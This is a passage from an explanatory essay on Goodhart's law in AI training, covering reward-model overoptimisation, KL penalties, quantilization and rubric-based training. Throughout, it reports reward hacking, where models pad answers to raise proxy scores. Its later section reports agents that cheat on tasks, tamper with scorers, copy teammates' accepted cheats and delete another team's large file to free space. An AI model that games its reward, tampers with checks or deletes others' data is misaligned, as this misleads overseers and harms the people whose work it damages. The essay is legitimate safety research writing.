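Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption and study two kinds of dependence. They call Goodhart's law *benign* when the goal and the error are jointly normal and the goal varies more, because expected V still grows without limit even though its correlation with the proxy goes to zero. They call it *strong* only when the goal falls to its minimum, so the independent power-law case above, where the goal falls only to its average, is *weak* in their terms.

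Their example of the strong form has a goal that cannot fall below zero and a heavy-tailed error that tends to be large when the goal is small. Selecting for a high proxy then mostly selects for a large error, and therefore for a small goal. Perhaps surprisingly, the expected goal shrinks faster when the error has a lighter tail. As the threshold m rises, the expected goal shrinks in proportion to 1/m² if the error's density falls as 1/x³, and in proportion to 1/m³ if it falls as 1/x⁴.

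## What experiments on AI training show

The developers of a language model face much the same problem as the scout. They want good answers (V), but the model produces too many during training for people to judge them all. So the developers collect human judgements on a sample, usually choices between two answers to the same prompt, and train a *reward model* to predict those choices. Its score is the proxy (U), and they train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The reward model has learned from ordinary answers, as the scout has learned from men of ordinary height, but training pushes the language model towards answers unlike those.

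In *Embedded Agency* (2018), a long essay on agents that are part of the world they act on, Demski and Garrabrant consider extremal Goodhart harder to foresee than regressional Goodhart because behaviour changes sharply, often with little warning. The proxy may show no sign of failing while optimisation is weak. A developer could test a model throughout mild training, see steady improvement, and learn nothing about what stronger training would do.

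### A gold model in place of people

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reported the founding experiment, which found a more gradual failure. It studied *overoptimisation*, which means pushing a proxy past the point where the goal stops improving or gets worse. Detecting this required measuring the goal repeatedly, and human judgements were too expensive, so a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on the gold model's choices and served as proxies.

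Gao and colleagues optimised against each proxy in two ways. In *best-of-n* selection, the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. In *reinforcement learning*, training changes the model itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell.

They measured the amount of optimisation by *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence), which expresses how far the trained model has moved from its starting point:

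KL = Σ P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x))

P(x) is the probability that the trained model gives answer x, Q(x) is the same probability for the starting model, and the sum runs over all possible answers. The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero if the two models behave identically. If the trained model gives only answers from a set that made up 1 per cent of the starting model's output, in the same proportions as before, the divergence is log 100, or 4.6 nats. For best-of-n, it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 nats when n is 1,000.

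Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence and R for the gain in gold score, Gao and colleagues fitted these curves:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. A larger β makes the peak earlier and lower. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance.

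Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results well when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. So in this setting the failure was smooth and predictable, which counts against the picture in *Embedded Agency*. But they could predict it only because they had the gold score. The proxy score kept rising, so a developer who looked only at the proxy would not have noticed a problem. Gao and colleagues also mention earlier work by Pan and colleagues that found abrupt transitions in some environments.

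They attribute most of the fall, and the β term, to extremal Goodhart. They argue partly by elimination. Regressional Goodhart with normal noise cannot produce a peak, so they use it to explain only the gap between the proxy's slope and α. As an example of extremal Goodhart, they suggest that longer answers might always be better in the reward model's training data, so that it learns to favour length without limit. No experiment in the paper separates the mechanisms, so this attribution is an interpretation of the curves, but it fits the finding that β shrinks smoothly as the reward model gets larger. Increasing the language model from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters barely changed the KL divergence at which the gold score peaked.

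The gold model is also a stand-in. Any difference between its choices and what people really want lies outside the experiment.

### A wall in the way

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) looked for the same rise and fall in small artificial worlds, including grids, trees and randomly generated sets of states, where they could calculate the true reward exactly. For each world, they drew two random reward functions, treated one as the true reward, and made ten proxies by blending the two in different proportions. They then found the best behaviour for each proxy at increasing levels of optimisation pressure. The true reward fell from its peak in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. That percentage depends on the worlds and rewards they sampled, so it can't be used to estimate how often real training goes wrong.

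The explanation is geometric. Each way of behaving corresponds to a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps given less weight. All the possible points form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction in this space. If the true and proxy directions are less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the proxy's direction raises both rewards until the point hits a face of the solid. After that, the only way to raise the proxy is to move along the face, which can lower the true reward.

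A two-dimensional example shows how optimizing a proxy can first raise the true reward and then lower it. Suppose the proxy is x + y/2, the true reward is x − y/2, and x cannot exceed 1. If we start from zero and move in the direction that increases the proxy fastest, we reach the limit on x at x = 1, y = 0.5, where the true reward is 0.75. After that, only y can increase. When y reaches 1, the proxy has risen from 1.25 to 1.5, but the true reward has fallen to 0.5.

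This is close to Garrabrant's circle, where a limit on what is possible eventually matters more than the correlation. The formulas for the two rewards are the same on both sides of the turning point, and no reward model was trained on too narrow a sample. So a proxy can fail when it is optimized hard, even if its relation to the goal never changes, once the easy ways of raising both have run out.

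The same geometry gives a rule for *early stopping*, which requires an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. The rule is to stop training when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's direction vector. In the example above, the proxy gains 1.12 per unit of distance before the wall and 0.5 along it. The threshold is 0.89, so training stops at the wall.

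In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true reward, but it also gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of world. This is because it stops training as soon as *any* possible true reward within the permitted angle would decline. A scout with a similar rule would never sign Wadlow but might also pass over Wembanyama.

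### Rubrics and automatic checks

Many developers now replace the single reward-model score with a *rubric*, a list of criteria for each prompt, and have another model check which criteria an answer meets. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used rubrics to train a model with 7 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions. They used a weak checker (GPT-4o-mini) and a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three frontier models that played no part in the training graded the same answers with the same rubrics. *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends a similar precaution, which is to optimise with one proxy and estimate the true value with a second whose errors are independent.

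The weak checker agreed with the panel on 83 per cent of medical criteria before training. The scores it gave then rose sharply, while the panel's levelled off. Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of criteria the checker had begun to mark as met that the whole panel rejected. On medical questions, that share rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training. With the strong checker, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

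However, the kinds of error hardly changed. Throughout training, both checkers accepted answers that met only half of a two-part criterion or were merely on the right topic. Training made these mistakes more common, which looks more like heavy selection for errors that were there from the start than like a new regime.

A better checker did not solve the whole problem. After medical training with the strong checker, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of prompts. Without a rubric, judges from the same three models preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 per cent. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness and 0.85 for factual correctness. About 90 per cent of the rubric weight rewarded the presence of something, so the model could score by adding material. This resembles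 the failure that Gao and colleagues imagined with answer length. The evidence for the cause is correlational, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a true reward that a program can calculate without a panel. A model with 4 billion parameters explains why a computer's access rules allow or block a request, and the program can identify exactly which features of the request decided the outcome. The experiment compares training on this exact score with training on various flawed ones. The model's true score started at 0.731.

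| Reward used in training | Chance that the worse of two explanations scores higher | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0 | 0.838 and 0.905 (two runs) |
| Cannot tell some related features apart | 0.030 | 0.844 |
| Checks only that no deciding feature is missing | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Checks only that the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.208 | 0.667 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |

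The rewards in the third and fourth rows cannot detect padding, and the model learned to pad. In one late explanation, it cited eight features when only three mattered. Under the reward in the fourth row, the proxy score reached 0.940 while the true score fell. Checking only the decision gave a ranking no better than chance, but it did less damage because every answer soon earned full marks, which left the model almost nothing to learn from.

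Arunkumar and colleagues calculated the middle column before any training, using explanations they had built to range from precise to heavily padded. Those values, together with a short pilot run, predicted which kind of failure would follow. The size of the damage did not replicate across setups, but the direction did in all ten replication runs of the fourth-row reward. So at least some of these failures can be foreseen by testing the proxy on constructed extreme cases, much as a scout might ask how a nine-foot man would move before looking for one. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) makes the related argument that, for rubrics, the proxy's accuracy among the highest-quality answers determines the result of training, and its average accuracy is a poor guide.

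### Cheating by current agents

Proxies still fail in the newest systems. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

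We can't identify the mechanism from these rates, because they pool agents that tamper with the scorer, agents that reach a target in a way that undermines its purpose, and agents that cross a boundary. Faisal describes an agent that had to free space in a shared store and deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using. That could be extremal Goodhart, with free space as the proxy, while tampering with a scorer is closer to the adversarial type. To recognise overoptimisation, we would need to see performance on the goal rise and then fall as optimisation pressure increases, but a cheating rate is a single measurement that doesn't record the pressure.

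The rate also depends on the agent's surroundings. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, with no further training of the models in between.

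### Staying close to the start

In his post, Garrabrant names two remedies for extremal Goodhart, *regularization* and *quantilization*. Both are meant to keep the proxy value high but within the familiar range.

In training against a reward model, regularization usually means subtracting a penalty proportional to the model's KL divergence from its starting point. Gao and colleagues tried several penalty strengths. At any given distance from the starting point, the gold score was no better than without the penalty. The penalty only made the model settle earlier, so it worked like early stopping, although they warn that the result may be sensitive to their settings.

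*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail altogether when the reward error is heavy-tailed, because a model can behave as before almost all the time and very occasionally produce an answer whose error raises its reward enormously. Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x³ in a heavy-tailed case and e^(−x) in a light-tailed one. Each row below describes a change that raises the average reward by at least 10.

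| Size of error | How often the trained model exceeds it | KL divergence, power-law error | KL divergence, exponential error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 answer in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 answer in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With power-law error, the same gain in reward incurs a smaller penalty as the errors get rarer and larger, until the penalty is almost zero. The quality of a typical answer does not improve at all. With exponential error, the penalty does not shrink in this way.

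The proof shows that such models exist, but Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training is more likely to produce other models. They also examined two real reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 answers from a chat model, the larger one's scores looked roughly normally distributed. A direct search for high-scoring text found only sequences so improbable that using the best one 1 per cent of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by about 0.02. The search could not cover every sequence, and one plot of scores on random text was ambiguous, but the evidence suggests that the reward distributions have light tails.

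Independent, light-tailed errors should not cause overoptimisation, but Gao and colleagues observed plenty of it. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on the goal, so that answers with a large error in their favour also tend to be bad. The later experiments support this explanation. Rubric scores lie between 0 and 1, so their errors cannot have heavy tails, yet the answers still got worse. Wadlow also fits the explanation, since one disease caused both his height and his bad legs.

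Quantilization means choosing at random among the better options instead of taking the top one. A scout who drew a name at random from the tallest 1 per cent of 100 million men would have a one in a million chance of drawing Wadlow. In the circle model from the previous section, a random member of the top 1 per cent has an expected ability of about 1.95, close to the peak of 2.1, compared with 0.75 for the tallest in two billion.

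None of the training experiments above tried quantilization, but some of their results apply to it. Drawing from the top 1 per cent of a model's answers gives a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the starting model, the same as best-of-n with n of about 270. It makes any given answer at most 100 times as likely as before, which is reassuring only if fewer than one in 100 of the starting model's answers are disastrous. Drawing from a smaller top fraction weakens this protection, and if the error is heavy-tailed, the expected value of the goal can fall back to the average, as in the scout's list of mistyped heights.

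A developer can also collect new judgements of the answers that training has produced and fit a new reward model to them. Under the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted, splitting a distance d into k such rounds would add βd log k to the gold score, if the constants stay the same from round to round. Similarly, the scout could watch some very tall men play before looking for taller ones.

### How a trained model differs from a tall man

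Wadlow's measured height of 8 ft 11 in was accurate, and only the inference from height to basketball ability failed. A reward model's score, by contrast, is itself a prediction of quality, so it may be meaningless for an unusual answer.

The scout also can't change the candidates' heights. Best-of-n selection is closest to what the scout does, because it picks from answers the model would have given anyway, whereas reinforcement learning changes what the model produces. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its starting point than best-of-n did for a similar effect. Yet when they plotted gold score against proxy score, the two methods looked alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. The comparison with the scout therefore applies to reinforcement learning better than one might expect.

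The basketball analogy holds up less well once a model can search for flaws in the proxy. Scouts' preference for height doesn't make anyone taller, but a model that happens to pad its answers earns more reward when the proxy favors length, so it learns to pad more. Scouts could also see Wadlow's leg braces, while a training process may have no way to detect an exploit. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a theoretical study of training with pass-or-fail checks, derives conditions under which the information available during training cannot distinguish a correct answer from one that exploits the checker.

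A capable model might do this deliberately, which would be adversarial Goodhart. *Goodhart Taxonomy* points out that the two types can combine, since an adversary can manipulate a few extreme cases more easily than all the ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak for such strategies and warned that their curves might not apply to stronger ones. Some agents now tamper with their scorers, so the curves fitted in 2022 may not hold for them.
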